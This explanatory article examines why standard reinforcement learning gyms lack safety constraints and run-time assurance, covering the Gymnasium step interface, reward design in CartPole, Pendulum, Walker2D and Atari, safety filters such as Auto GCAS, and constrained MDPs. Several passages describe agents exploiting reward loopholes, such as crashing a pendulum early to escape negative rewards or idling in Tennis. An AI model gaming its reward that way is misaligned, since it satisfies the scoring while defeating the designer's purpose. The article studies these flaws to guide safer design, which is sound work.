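# Safety constraints and run-time assurance in reinforcement learning environments: what the standard gyms omit, and the consequences for safety-critical control

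## What are a gym, a safety constraint and run-time assurance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers mostly train agents in simulation, where early failures do no damage. A *gym* is a simulated environment, or a collection of them, with a shared software interface for training and comparing agents. The best-known gyms contain small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and old Atari video games. In these gyms, an agent's score is the reward it collects.

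Engineers who want to put a learned controller on an aircraft, a spacecraft or a robot need it to satisfy *safety constraints*, which are conditions that must hold regardless of the reward. Often they also want *run-time assurance*, a mechanism that checks a controller's actions while the system runs and changes those that would lead to a violation. Much research on reinforcement learning uses neither, and how much that matters once an agent leaves the simulator is unclear.

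### The reinforcement learning loop

In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, an agent tries to land a small rocket on the moon. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* of eight numbers, which give the lander's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical speed, its tilt, how fast it is turning, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The agent then picks one of four *actions*: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing.

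The simulator works out where the lander goes next and returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. The reward rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as the lander tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. The loop of observation, action and reward repeats until the lander crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest, which ends the *episode*. A crash subtracts 100 points, and a safe landing adds 100.

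The rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes is its *policy*, usually a neural network. At first the policy is little better than random, and the lander falls out of the sky. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network, over many episodes, so as to raise the *return*, the total reward in one episode. Each episode of Lunar Lander starts with a random shove, so returns vary even for a fixed policy, and the algorithm aims at the average:

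maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the number of steps in the episode, and E is the expected value over all possible episodes. The Farama Foundation counts an episode as a solution if its return is at least 200.

In *Basic Usage*, the Farama Foundation's guide for beginners, nobody shows the agent how to land. Instead, the designer builds an environment where the agent "can experiment safely" and learn from the consequences. "Safely" is reasonable there, since a crash only produces a number. But this also means that everything the designer cares about, including not crashing, has to reach the agent through the reward.

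### Why researchers share gyms

The name "gym" comes from software that OpenAI released in 2016. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of tasks that all work with the same few commands, and a website where people could post their results. The first release had classic control tasks, Atari games, simulated robots, the board game Go, and exercises such as adding long numbers.

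Before that, researchers could choose from several separate collections, and results on one task were hard to compare with results on another. Even small changes to a task can make scores impossible to compare. For example, the second version of Lunar Lander added the points for leg contact, rescaled the reward and gave the lander a stronger push at the start, so its scores can't be compared with those from the first version. Brockman and colleagues dealt with this by giving every environment a version number and raising it whenever the environment changed.

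They also proposed two ways to judge an algorithm, both based on reward. One is final performance, the average return once learning is complete. The other is the amount of experience the algorithm needs, for instance the number of episodes before its average return passes some threshold.

Gym became the common standard, and Gymnasium is its maintained successor. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) presents the new library as a remedy for the same problem: without standard environments, researchers struggle to compare and build on each other's work. Anyone with a new algorithm can run it on the pole, the lander and the Atari games within a day or so and compare it with published results. But when researchers all use the same tasks, their experiments all omit whatever those tasks leave out.

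### Safety-critical systems and safety constraints

A control system reads sensors and sets engines, motors or control surfaces. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight (2002) calls a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously harm property or the environment. His examples are medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. Because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, a control method that is harmless when it balances a simulated pole can be safety-critical when it flies an aircraft.

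The standard of proof changes too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several universities, explains that in commercial aviation a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets its safety constraints under any failure more likely than that. Test flights can't establish such a rate, since a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysis, and large neural networks are hard to analyse.

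What they analyse against is a set of constraints. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, a lead and a wingman, which must never come within 30 metres of each other. If the lead is at position (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the constraint is

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

at every moment of the flight. The square root is the distance between the two aircraft, so the left-hand side is the margin that remains in metres.

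This inequality does not depend on how well the wingman does its job. A reward for formation flying might go up for holding position and down for wasting fuel, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. But a separation of 29 metres violates the constraint however much fuel the wingman saves.

A wingman 31 metres from the lead satisfies the constraint, but it may be closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent can prevent a collision. Enforcing the constraint therefore requires predicting the aircraft's motion and knowing what it is physically able to do.

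### Run-time assurance

Hobbs and colleagues begin their tutorial with an incident over Arizona on 5 May 2016. A student pilot was practising a fighter manoeuvre in an F-16, with his instructor in a second jet. He was turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, at more than 400 knots, when he lost consciousness. The jet went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then said to pull up, and the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control. It rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

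The Air Force news report *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit, 2016) describes what the student remembers. He woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, saw the ground coming and started to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already acted. Unlike the voice warning and the radio calls, Auto GCAS could help a pilot who was not awake.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the jet would follow in a recovery and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. When the path touches the profile, allowing for a safety buffer, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the terrain is clear. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.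 *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the figures may differ only because one page is newer.

Auto GCAS is one example of a general arrangement. A *primary controller* proposes an action to carry out the task. A *safety filter* takes the proposed action and the system's current state, and returns a safe action. If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. If not, the filter alters it or hands control to a *backup controller*, which is simpler and which engineers trust to keep the system safe. In the F-16, the student was the primary controller, the roll and pull-up was the backup, and the constraint was to stay clear of the ground.

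Hobbs and colleagues give the filter two objectives, in this order: enforce the constraints, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the primary controller's command. The scheme can fail without the second objective, because users may switch off a filter that intervenes unnecessarily, and then it can't protect them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

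The controller being checked that day was a human, but it could have been a neural network. The filter works from the state of the aircraft and the proposed input, regardless of where the input came from. This makes run-time assurance attractive for reinforcement learning, because engineers can verify the filter without analysing the inside of the network, and they don't have to repeat the work each time someone retrains it. Reinforcement learning researchers call the controller a policy and the control input an action, and they often call the filter a shield.

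*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) works out the safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly a wingman up to a crewed lead aircraft. The run-time assurance system would monitor both aircraft and the network's output, and intervene to prevent a collision or to keep the wingman inside a permitted area. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) uses drones in place of spacecraft to test reinforcement learning with run-time assurance outside simulation.

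The primary controller's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. Their guarantees also apply to a mathematical model of the system, and no longer hold when the real machine differs too much from that model. A filter adds cost and more parts that can fail, so they advise using a simple controller instead where one would do the job.

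### The claim about gyms, and the two omissions in it

In 2022 Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues published *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*. They acknowledge that shared gyms have helped researchers innovate quickly, and they name classic control and Atari as the standard environments. But they criticize many gyms in the literature for including neither safety constraints nor run-time assurance that intervenes when an agent violates them. They add that aerospace had no standard set of environments.

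The claim is about many gyms, not all, and it describes the field as it stood in 2022. The paper also introduced new environments to fill the gap, which was a reason to stress the claim. The claim may still be right, but it needs checking against the gyms themselves.

A gym can omit two separate things, the safety constraint and run-time assurance. Suppose a gym simulates the wingman and the lead aircraft. If its designers specify only the 30-metre constraint, the gym can record every breach, usually as a *cost*, a signal kept separate from the reward. Researchers will know how often the wingman breached the constraint, but nothing in the environment will stop it from flying straight into the lead. If the designers also add run-time assurance, the filter turns the wingman away before the breach, so the wingman ends up somewhere the agent's own action would not have taken it.

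*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) provides safety constraints without run-time assurance. In some of its tasks, a simulated robot earns more reward by moving faster but must also respect a speed limit. No component overrides a robot that is about to break the limit. Run-time assurance without a constraint hardly makes sense, because a filter needs a condition to enforce. Lunar Lander has neither a safety constraint nor run-time assurance. Its 100-point penalty for a crash is part of the reward, on the same scale as the penalty for using fuel.

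When a gym states no safety constraint, researchers have no agreed measure of how often an agent does something dangerous, and two agents with the same return look equally good. Without run-time assurance, researchers may know exactly how often the agent breaks the rules on its own but still not know how it will behave on an aircraft with a filter that stops some of its actions from reaching the controls.

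## What do the standard environments leave out, and why?

Researchers can only measure what a gym reports, so the software interface is a good place to look for missing safety constraints. OpenAI Gym and Gymnasium have a very small interface. The `reset` command puts the simulation in a starting state and begins an episode. The `step` command takes one action, advances the simulation by one time step and returns the result. As Towers and colleagues point out, `step` is the only way to move the simulation forward, so an agent can learn the consequences of an action only from what that call returns.

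### What one call to step returns

In the 2016 version by Brockman and colleagues, `step` returned four values: the next observation, the reward, a flag called `done` that was true when the episode had ended, and a collection of extra data called `info`. Gymnasium splits the flag in two and returns five:

`observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)`

The two flags show that the episode is over and roughly why. The Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for this interface, describes `info` as "auxiliary diagnostic information" for debugging, learning and logging, and suggests including performance metrics, hidden variables or the individual reward terms.

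Neither version of `step` has a return value for cost. An agent that breaks a safety constraint and carries on receives an observation and a reward, just as it would after any other step. `step` also doesn't report which action the simulator carried out, so if a safety filter replaced the agent's action with a safer one, none of the five values would record the change.

An environment declares an *action space*, the set of actions it accepts, such as any torque between −2 and 2 for a pendulum. This set is normally the same in every state, so it can't rule out a torque that is harmless when the pendulum is upright but dangerous when it is already falling.

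In version 1.3.0, the latest in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (22 April 2026), `step` still returns the same five values. A sixth looks unlikely soon, because the developers wrote in *Gymnasium v1.0*, the foundation's announcement of the 2024 release, that they intended that release to be "the final breaking change for the foreseeable future".

Users can still add a cost and a safety filter without changing the interface that the learning algorithm uses. Gymnasium lets them put a *wrapper* around an environment, which is a layer of code that intercepts its inputs and outputs. A wrapper could check the agent's action, pass either that action or a safer one to the simulator, and then write the cost and the executed action into `info`. Gymnasium already uses wrappers for other purposes, such as stopping an episode after a set number of steps.

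Even the single reward is a design choice. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* describes a related library's version of Gymnasium's two-legged walking robot, which returns two numbers at each step, one for speed and one for effort. Users can recover the original task by adding the two with fixed weights. The same approach would work for a reward and a cost.

So the omission is a matter of convention, but conventions have a strong effect here, as the history of the `done` flag shows. An episode can end because something happened in the task or because time ran out, and learning algorithms should treat these cases differently. The old interface recorded the difference in an entry inside `info`, but the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many implementations ignored it. It also reports that only one of the top four tutorials Google returned for one popular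 algorithm in July 2022 handled the two cases correctly.

The developers rejected fixes that would have kept old programs running, because those programs would have continued to ignore the difference without raising an error. They split the flag instead, which broke old code until someone repaired it. A cost inside `info` would be as easy to miss as the old entry. An algorithm that doesn't read it will train normally and report a return, and nobody will notice that the cost was never used. Newcomers have little reason to look for it, since the Farama Foundation's beginners' guide calls `info` "usually not needed for basic learning".

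### How the end of an episode decides which dangers count

The two flags also affect safety directly. *Termination* means the episode ended because of the state the system reached, such as a goal or a crash, while *truncation* means it ended for a reason outside the task, usually a time limit.

The difference matters because most algorithms learn by estimating the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with a new target:

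- if the episode terminated: target = r
- otherwise: target = r + γ × V(next state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the current estimate of value, and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count less. The algorithm sets the value of everything after termination to zero, but after truncation it estimates the reward the agent would have received had the episode continued.

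Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a race in which a car has to finish a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car that crosses it at full speed just before hitting a wall loses nothing, because the simulation stops before the crash. The agent therefore has an incentive to brake too late on the last lap. If the finish line truncates the episode instead, the algorithm estimates the value of the car's final state as though the race continued. That value is low for a car heading for a wall at full speed, so the agent learns to finish more slowly and in control.

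Neither version contains a constraint against crashing. Whether the agent learned to avoid the wall depended only on where the environment's designer ended the episode and how they labeled the ending, though a car on a real track would have to stop in either case.

Labelling an ending as truncation can also hide a violation. The Farama Foundation says designers may use truncation when an agent physically goes out of bounds. If a robot leaves its permitted area and the environment reports truncation, the algorithm fills in the reward the robot would have earned by carrying on, so the learning target includes no penalty for leaving. Truncation would be the wrong label for an aircraft that crosses a boundary it must never cross.

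Termination isn't always a punishment either. It sets the agent's future return to zero, which is worse than continuing if the rewards are positive but better than continuing if they are all negative.

### What failure costs in four standard tasks

In CartPole, the task that most newcomers start with, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the episode terminates if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps. The agent gets one point for every step, including the step on which it fails.

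These limits look somewhat like safety constraints, but failure subtracts nothing from the score. The agent only misses the points it would have earned later. The task's reward threshold is 475, so a policy that dropped the pole at step 480 of every episode would pass with a failure rate of 100%. A researcher could count failures with the termination flag, which in this task is true only when the agent has failed.

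CartPole has an optional setting that restores an older reward of −1 for a step that ends in failure and zero for every other step. The average return is then the negative of the failure rate. The default setting rewards time upright. A policy that never drops the pole gets the top score under both rewards, but two policies that sometimes drop it can rank differently under each.

Pendulum has no failure at all. The agent applies a torque to one end of a rod and tries to swing it upright and hold it there. In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* the reward at each step is

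r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 u²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity and u is the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands still and upright with no torque. The worst is about −16.3. Every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, whatever the rod does. A rod that whirls past the bottom at full speed just has a low score for those steps, and there is no angle or speed that the agent must avoid.

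In the Atari games, the reward comes from the game's own scoring. In the Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and scores points for each brick according to its colour. The documentation page lists no points lost when the ball gets past the paddle. The agent loses one of its five lives, and the game continues until none are left.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to tell the agent when it loses a life. The number of lives left is available in `info` and could serve as a rough danger signal. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain that agents often struggle to learn what losing a life means when an episode ends only at game over. Some earlier work therefore ended each training episode at the first lost life, which can teach an agent to avoid dying, but other researchers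 found that this can lower the agent's score. The 2017 paper, a leading guide to good practice, recommended using only the game-over signal, partly because the life-loss signal was of doubtful use and partly because lives are specific to particular games.

A common preprocessing step weakens penalties further. Scores vary widely between Atari games, so many agents are trained only on the sign of each reward (+1, 0 or −1). These agents learn from a 1,000-point penalty as if it were a 1-point penalty.

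Atari environments already override some of the agent's actions, but not for safety. The original games are fully deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves without looking at the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*, which give the game a set probability at each time step of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists 25% as the default in the current versions. One algorithm that relied on memorisation averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix without sticky actions and 308 with them. The best-known game environments have therefore long had code between the agent and the game that replaces some actions. A safety filter would go in the same place, but would choose which actions to replace based on their consequences rather than at random.

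The last of the four tasks is the closest to a real machine. Walker2D is a two-legged robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is popular in robotics research. The agent controls six joints. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* defines the reward at each step as

r = 1 + v − 0.001 × ‖u‖²

where the 1 is a bonus for being "healthy", v is the forward speed in metres per second and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared joint torques. The robot is healthy while its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and tilts no more than 1 radian. By default the episode terminates when it stops being healthy, and otherwise runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

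A fall therefore loses the robot the reward from the rest of the episode, but a fast robot that falls can still outscore a slower one that stays upright. A robot that walks steadily at 1 metre per second for all 1,000 steps gets a return of about 2,000, while one that sprints at 4 metres per second and falls after 500 steps gets about 2,500. The torque term is never more than 0.006 per step, so it barely changes these totals.

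Walker2D comes closest to reporting safety separately, because it lists the health bonus as its own entry in `info`. But it doesn't limit speed, how hard the feet hit the ground, or anything else that might break a real robot.

Some of these environments, such as CartPole and Walker2D, do define failure, using conditions that a robotics engineer would recognise as worth enforcing. But the main penalty for failing is the reward the agent misses, so enough reward elsewhere can make up for it. None of the environments has a component that intervenes to prevent failure.

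### Adding a safety limit to the pendulum

How much work would it take to add a safety constraint to one of these tasks? Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, did this for Pendulum, following an earlier study, so that they could train agents with and without run-time assurance. Their constraint is one line:

1 − |θ| ≥ 0

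The rod must stay within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. The paper mistakenly gives this as 46 degrees, probably because it limits starting positions to 0.8 radians, which is about 46 degrees.

In the standard task the rod starts at any angle, so about two thirds of all episodes would begin in violation of the safety constraint. Hamilton and colleagues start it within 0.8 radians of upright, moving at no more than 1 radian per second. This changes the problem from swinging the rod up to keeping it upright.

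The motor also has to be stronger. In Hamilton and colleagues' equations of motion, gravity accelerates the rod away from upright by 15 sin θ and a motor torque u accelerates it by 3u, so holding the rod still at angle θ takes a torque of 5 sin θ. The standard maximum of 2 is enough only up to about 24 degrees. A rod at rest at 0.8 radians would need about 3.6, so it would fall whatever torque the agent or a safety filter chose. Hamilton and colleagues allow torques up to 15, which is enough to hold the rod at any angle.

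The episode ends when the rod crosses the limit. If it continued, the agent would also have to learn to swing the rod back up, which is a separate task. The paper similarly argues that a simulation should stop when a vehicle crashes, because a simulated vehicle may be able to drive away but a real one probably can't. Breaking a speed limit is different, since the vehicle can slow down again. Ending the episode also makes violations easy to find, because any episode shorter than 200 steps must contain one.

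But ending the episode at a violation can make the original reward favor violating the constraint quickly. All the rewards in Pendulum are zero or negative, so an agent that ends the episode early avoids later losses. For example, a mediocre policy that holds the rod still at half a radian loses about 0.26 points per step, or 51 over a full episode. If the agent instead pushes the rod outward at full torque from the same position, it crosses the limit in three steps and loses about 6.

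Hamilton and colleagues fixed this by adding 5 to the reward at every step, which makes most rewards positive. The effect on the expected return is

E[sum of (r + 5)] = E[sum of r] + 5 × E[T]

where T is the number of steps in the episode. In the standard task T is always 200, so the change would add 1,000 points to every policy and leave their ranking as it was. Once an episode can end early, it becomes a payment of 5 points for each step survived. The mediocre policy now scores about 949, and the one that slams the rod over scores about 9.

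Without the extra 5 points, even competent agents would have scored slightly worse than ones that failed on purpose. Trained agents in the study averaged about 988 points out of a possible 1,000, so they lost around 12 per episode, presumably mostly while bringing the rod upright from its random start. Deliberately slamming the rod over from a standing start takes four steps and loses only about 9.

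Agents found a similar loophole in Atari games that had no added constraint. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) compared learning agents with simple baselines on 55 games. In a few, such as Tennis, a policy that did nothing scored best, because an agent that in effect does not play never loses a point.

So a one-line constraint led to changes in the starting positions, the motor, the end of the episode and the reward. The pendulum still has no cost signal. Its constraint works by ending the episode early, so that the agent misses later reward. Whether losing reward in this way can substitute for a constraint is a separate question. The conversion does show that adding a limit to an existing gym takes more than specifying the limit, since a careless version would have trained agents to break it.

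### What the designers were trying to do

The people who built these environments explained their choices, and safety-critical control was not their subject.

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment, the software behind the Atari tasks, to test *general competency*, the ability of one algorithm to learn many different tasks without anyone tailoring it to each. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and made by somebody else, so that researchers could not design tests that favored their own methods. Old video games met all three criteria, and there were more than 500 of them. The team tuned their agents on five games and tested them on fifty others chosen at random.

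A safety constraint fits badly into that plan because someone would have to decide what counts as dangerous in each game, and the plan was meant to exclude such game-specific knowledge. The later advice to ignore lost lives follows the same reasoning. This explanation for the missing constraints has the most direct support of any, because Machado and colleagues stated the principle and applied it to a signal that was already available.

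Brockman and colleagues had more practical aims for Gym. They wanted software that was "maximally convenient and accessible" and results that stayed comparable over time. They cared about how much experience an algorithm needs because anyone with enough computing power can raise its final score. To keep Gym convenient, they standardised only the environment and let users design the agent as they liked.

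The 2016 paper "OpenAI Gym" doesn't discuss safety constraints. It mentions physical machines at the very end, in a list of future directions that includes "eventually" connecting Gym to robotic hardware and testing reinforcement learning in the real world. Starting with simulation and leaving out safety was reasonable in 2016. Algorithms then had trouble with many simulated tasks, and a benchmark that also required safety might have been too hard to show which ones were better.

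Gymnasium came later, and its developers, Towers and colleagues, hope their work will speed up the development of "safe, socially beneficial artificial intelligence". But the improvements they describe concern reproducibility, speed and correct handling of the end of an episode. They inherited an interface that many programs already relied on, and each change to it could disrupt those programs.

### Other likely reasons

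Some further explanations fit the evidence, although the designers did not give them as reasons for leaving out safety.

After a simulated crash, the program calls `reset` and the next episode begins. Atari researchers commonly train an agent for 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues put at about 38 days of continuous play, and the agent may lose thousands of games in that time. Because failures during training do almost no harm, researchers are under little pressure to count them, and even less to build something that prevents them.

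A single score also makes agents easy to compare. Gym began with a website of public scoreboards, although its creators hoped people would use them more to share ideas than to compete. When researchers compare only returns, an agent that earns 900 points beats one that earns 700. But if the first agent commits 30 violations and the second commits two, researchers who count violations have to agree on how many are acceptable before they can say which agent is better, and the answer will be different for a toy car and an ambulance.

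Constraints also depend on the domain. A minimum distance of 30 metres makes sense for two aircraft in formation but not for a pole on a cart. An interface for card games, Atari and walking robots can include a number called "cost", but someone who knows each task has to decide what it measures. This explains why a general library would leave constraints out of its core. It is a weaker reason for omitting them from a task like Walker2D, where sensible limits on speed or footstep force are not hard to think of.

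Run-time assurance is also hard to accommodate because a safety filter sits between the agent and the environment and is part of neither. Gym standardised the environment and left the agent to its users, and the Farama Foundation has kept to that division. When developers discussed replacing the `done` flag, the Foundation rejected a proposal for `step` to return the discount factor, partly because it thought Gym should describe only environments, regardless of how anyone solves them. By the same reasoning, a safety filter is outside Gym's scope.

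The filter also has to predict an action's effect before the simulator carries it out. Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum filter computes the next state under the agent's proposed torque, then simulates up to 100 further steps in which a backup controller tries to keep the rod inside the limit. If the controller fails, the filter rejects the torque. The filter can make these predictions because Hamilton and colleagues wrote the equations of motion into it. The usual `step` command can't preview an action because calling it carries the action out.

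The standard gyms hide their equations for a good reason. Much of the research that uses these gyms is on *model-free* algorithms, which learn from experience without a model of how the environment works. An agent with access to the simulator's internals could plan instead. The Atari software, for example, can save a game and return to that point later, so a planning program can try out moves and take them back. Bellemare and colleagues found that a planner that did this in Asterix scored 290,700 points, against 987 for the best learning agent. Hiding the model makes the test of learning fair, but a safety filter needs that model.

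Tools for previewing an action exist. The Atari software has a save-and-restore feature, and Gymnasium has a second, less used interface called `FuncEnv`, which exposes the function that computes the next state from the current state and an action. According to the Farama Foundation, `FuncEnv` was proposed partly because the ordinary interface makes planning and search difficult. A filter could use `FuncEnv` to preview actions in environments written for it, but most published results use the ordinary interface.

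Finally, old design choices persist because researchers need to compare new results with published ones. Under Gym's versioning rule, adding a constraint that ends episodes early, or a filter that changes actions, would create a new task with no published results. Even obvious flaws last a long time under this rule. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, the robot's left foot had about twice the friction of its right foot, and the Farama Foundation corrected this only in version 5. When the developers removed versions 2 and 3 of the MuJoCo tasks from Gymnasium in 2025, they moved them to another package for people who still needed them.

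It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. The lack of a model explains the missing safety filters better than the missing constraints, since a gym can count violations without predicting anything. Crashes do no damage in a simulator, which explains both omissions, but this reason no longer applies once the agent controls a real system.

### The newer, faster simulators

CartPole and Atari are old, and much current robotics research runs on simulators such as Brax and Isaac Lab, which use graphics processors to run many copies of a task in parallel. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which includes a table of benchmarks with and without safety, classes both simulators, like OpenAI Gym and Atari, as benchmarks without safety. It adds that training on such platforms still relies heavily on reward engineering, so designers have to express all the behaviour they want through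 the reward.

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX as a fast benchmark with safety constraints, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Their table sorts benchmarks with a yes or no and has no column for run-time assurance. They note as an exception that part of Safety-Gymnasium, the constrained benchmark from 2023, runs on graphics processors through an add-on called Safe Isaac Gym. CRAX itself runs on an accelerated version of MuJoCo, the simulator underneath Walker2D. Fast physics and safety constraints are evidently compatible, but the popular platforms lack a set of tasks that comes with constraints.

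Simulated crashes do no damage, but that is a weaker justification for these platforms than it was for Atari. Tomilin and colleagues note that researchers sometimes transfer policies trained on these platforms to physical robots, where a `reset` command cannot undo a crash.

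## Why is a penalty in the reward not the same as a safety constraint?

A designer can subtract points for crashes, as in Lunar Lander, and subtract more if agents still crash too often. One view is that a large enough penalty makes separate constraints in a gym unnecessary, and that every existing learning algorithm could use the penalty without changes.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons why a penalty in the reward is not the same as a safety constraint. First, nobody can convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns dangerous behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning, even if the final policy is safe.

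### Finding the right penalty

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route earns 10 points per run on average, but 1% of runs end in a crash. The slow route earns 8 points and never leads to a crash. If the designer subtracts a penalty p for each crash, the expected returns are:

- fast route: 10 − 0.01p
- slow route: 8

An agent that maximises expected return takes the fast route whenever the penalty p is below 200. A penalty of 150 therefore doesn't change the agent's choice, even though it cancels the reward from fifteen runs.

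The threshold depends on numbers that the designer rarely knows before training. If the fast route earned 12 points, the threshold would be 400. If crashes on the fast route fell to 0.1% of runs, it would be 2,000, because rarer crashes take a larger penalty to prevent. Making the fast route safer can therefore lead to more crashes. With a penalty of 1,000 and a crash rate of 1%, the agent keeps to the slow route and never crashes. If an engineer then fits better brakes that cut the fast route's crash rate to 0.1%, the fast route is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, so the agent switches to it and crashes rise from zero to one in a thousand runs.

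The agent is right to take the fast route under this reward, because other reward can offset a penalty, and at 1,000 points per crash the route is worth the risk. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Ray and colleagues, makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so that reckless driving is profitable if the pay is high enough.

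*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that designers find the level of risk at which taking a gamble and avoiding it have the same expected reward, then compare that level with the risk people consider acceptable. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and most of the reward functions they tested failed this check and two other basic ones.

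In practice, designers choose a penalty by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. The range of workable penalties can be narrow. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), a simulated four-legged robot heavily violated its constraint with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

The problem also arises outside robotics. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties throughout deep learning. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and none of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that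 a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked.

For some safety levels, no penalty works. Suppose the robot's designer accepts a crash rate of 0.5%. Any penalty below 200 gives a crash rate of 1%, and any above 200 gives zero. At exactly 200 the routes are tied, and the agent may choose either.

Adding a third route doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a middle route earns 8.5 points and has a 0.5% crash rate. For a designer who accepts that crash rate and wants the robot to take the same route every time, the middle route is the best of the three. But no penalty will make the agent take it. The fast route scores higher than the middle one at any penalty below 300, and the slow route does at any penalty above 100, so the middle route always loses to at least one of them. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with a continuous range of choices. In their example,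 the solution ignores the constraint at every penalty coefficient below 1 and is far more cautious than necessary at every coefficient above 1.

### Crashes during training

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that a route is dangerous by crashing on it. If the robot takes the fast route 1,000 times before it settles on the slow one, it will crash about ten times. A larger penalty might shorten this period, but the agent has to crash before it can lose any points. A physical robot would need repairs after every crash.

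This second reply is a good objection to penalties but a weaker argument for constraints, because stating a constraint doesn't prevent those ten crashes either. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical framework they recommend doesn't itself provide a way to satisfy a constraint throughout training. That requires a method such as an algorithm that changes the policy cautiously, or a safety filter.

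### The constrained Markov decision process

The framework they recommend is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the reinforcement learning loop, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A CMDP adds a cost at each step, separate from the reward, and a budget d for the total:

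maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here c₁ is the cost after the first step, and E is again the average over all possible episodes. The cost is usually 1 for a step on which the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of violations. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

For the delivery robot, each crash has a cost of 1, and the budget is the average number of crashes per run that the designer will accept. If the agent takes the fast route with probability q, its expected cost is 0.01q and its expected return is 8 + 2q. A budget of 0.005 limits q to one half. The best policy therefore takes the fast route half the time and averages 9 points per run and one crash per 200 runs.

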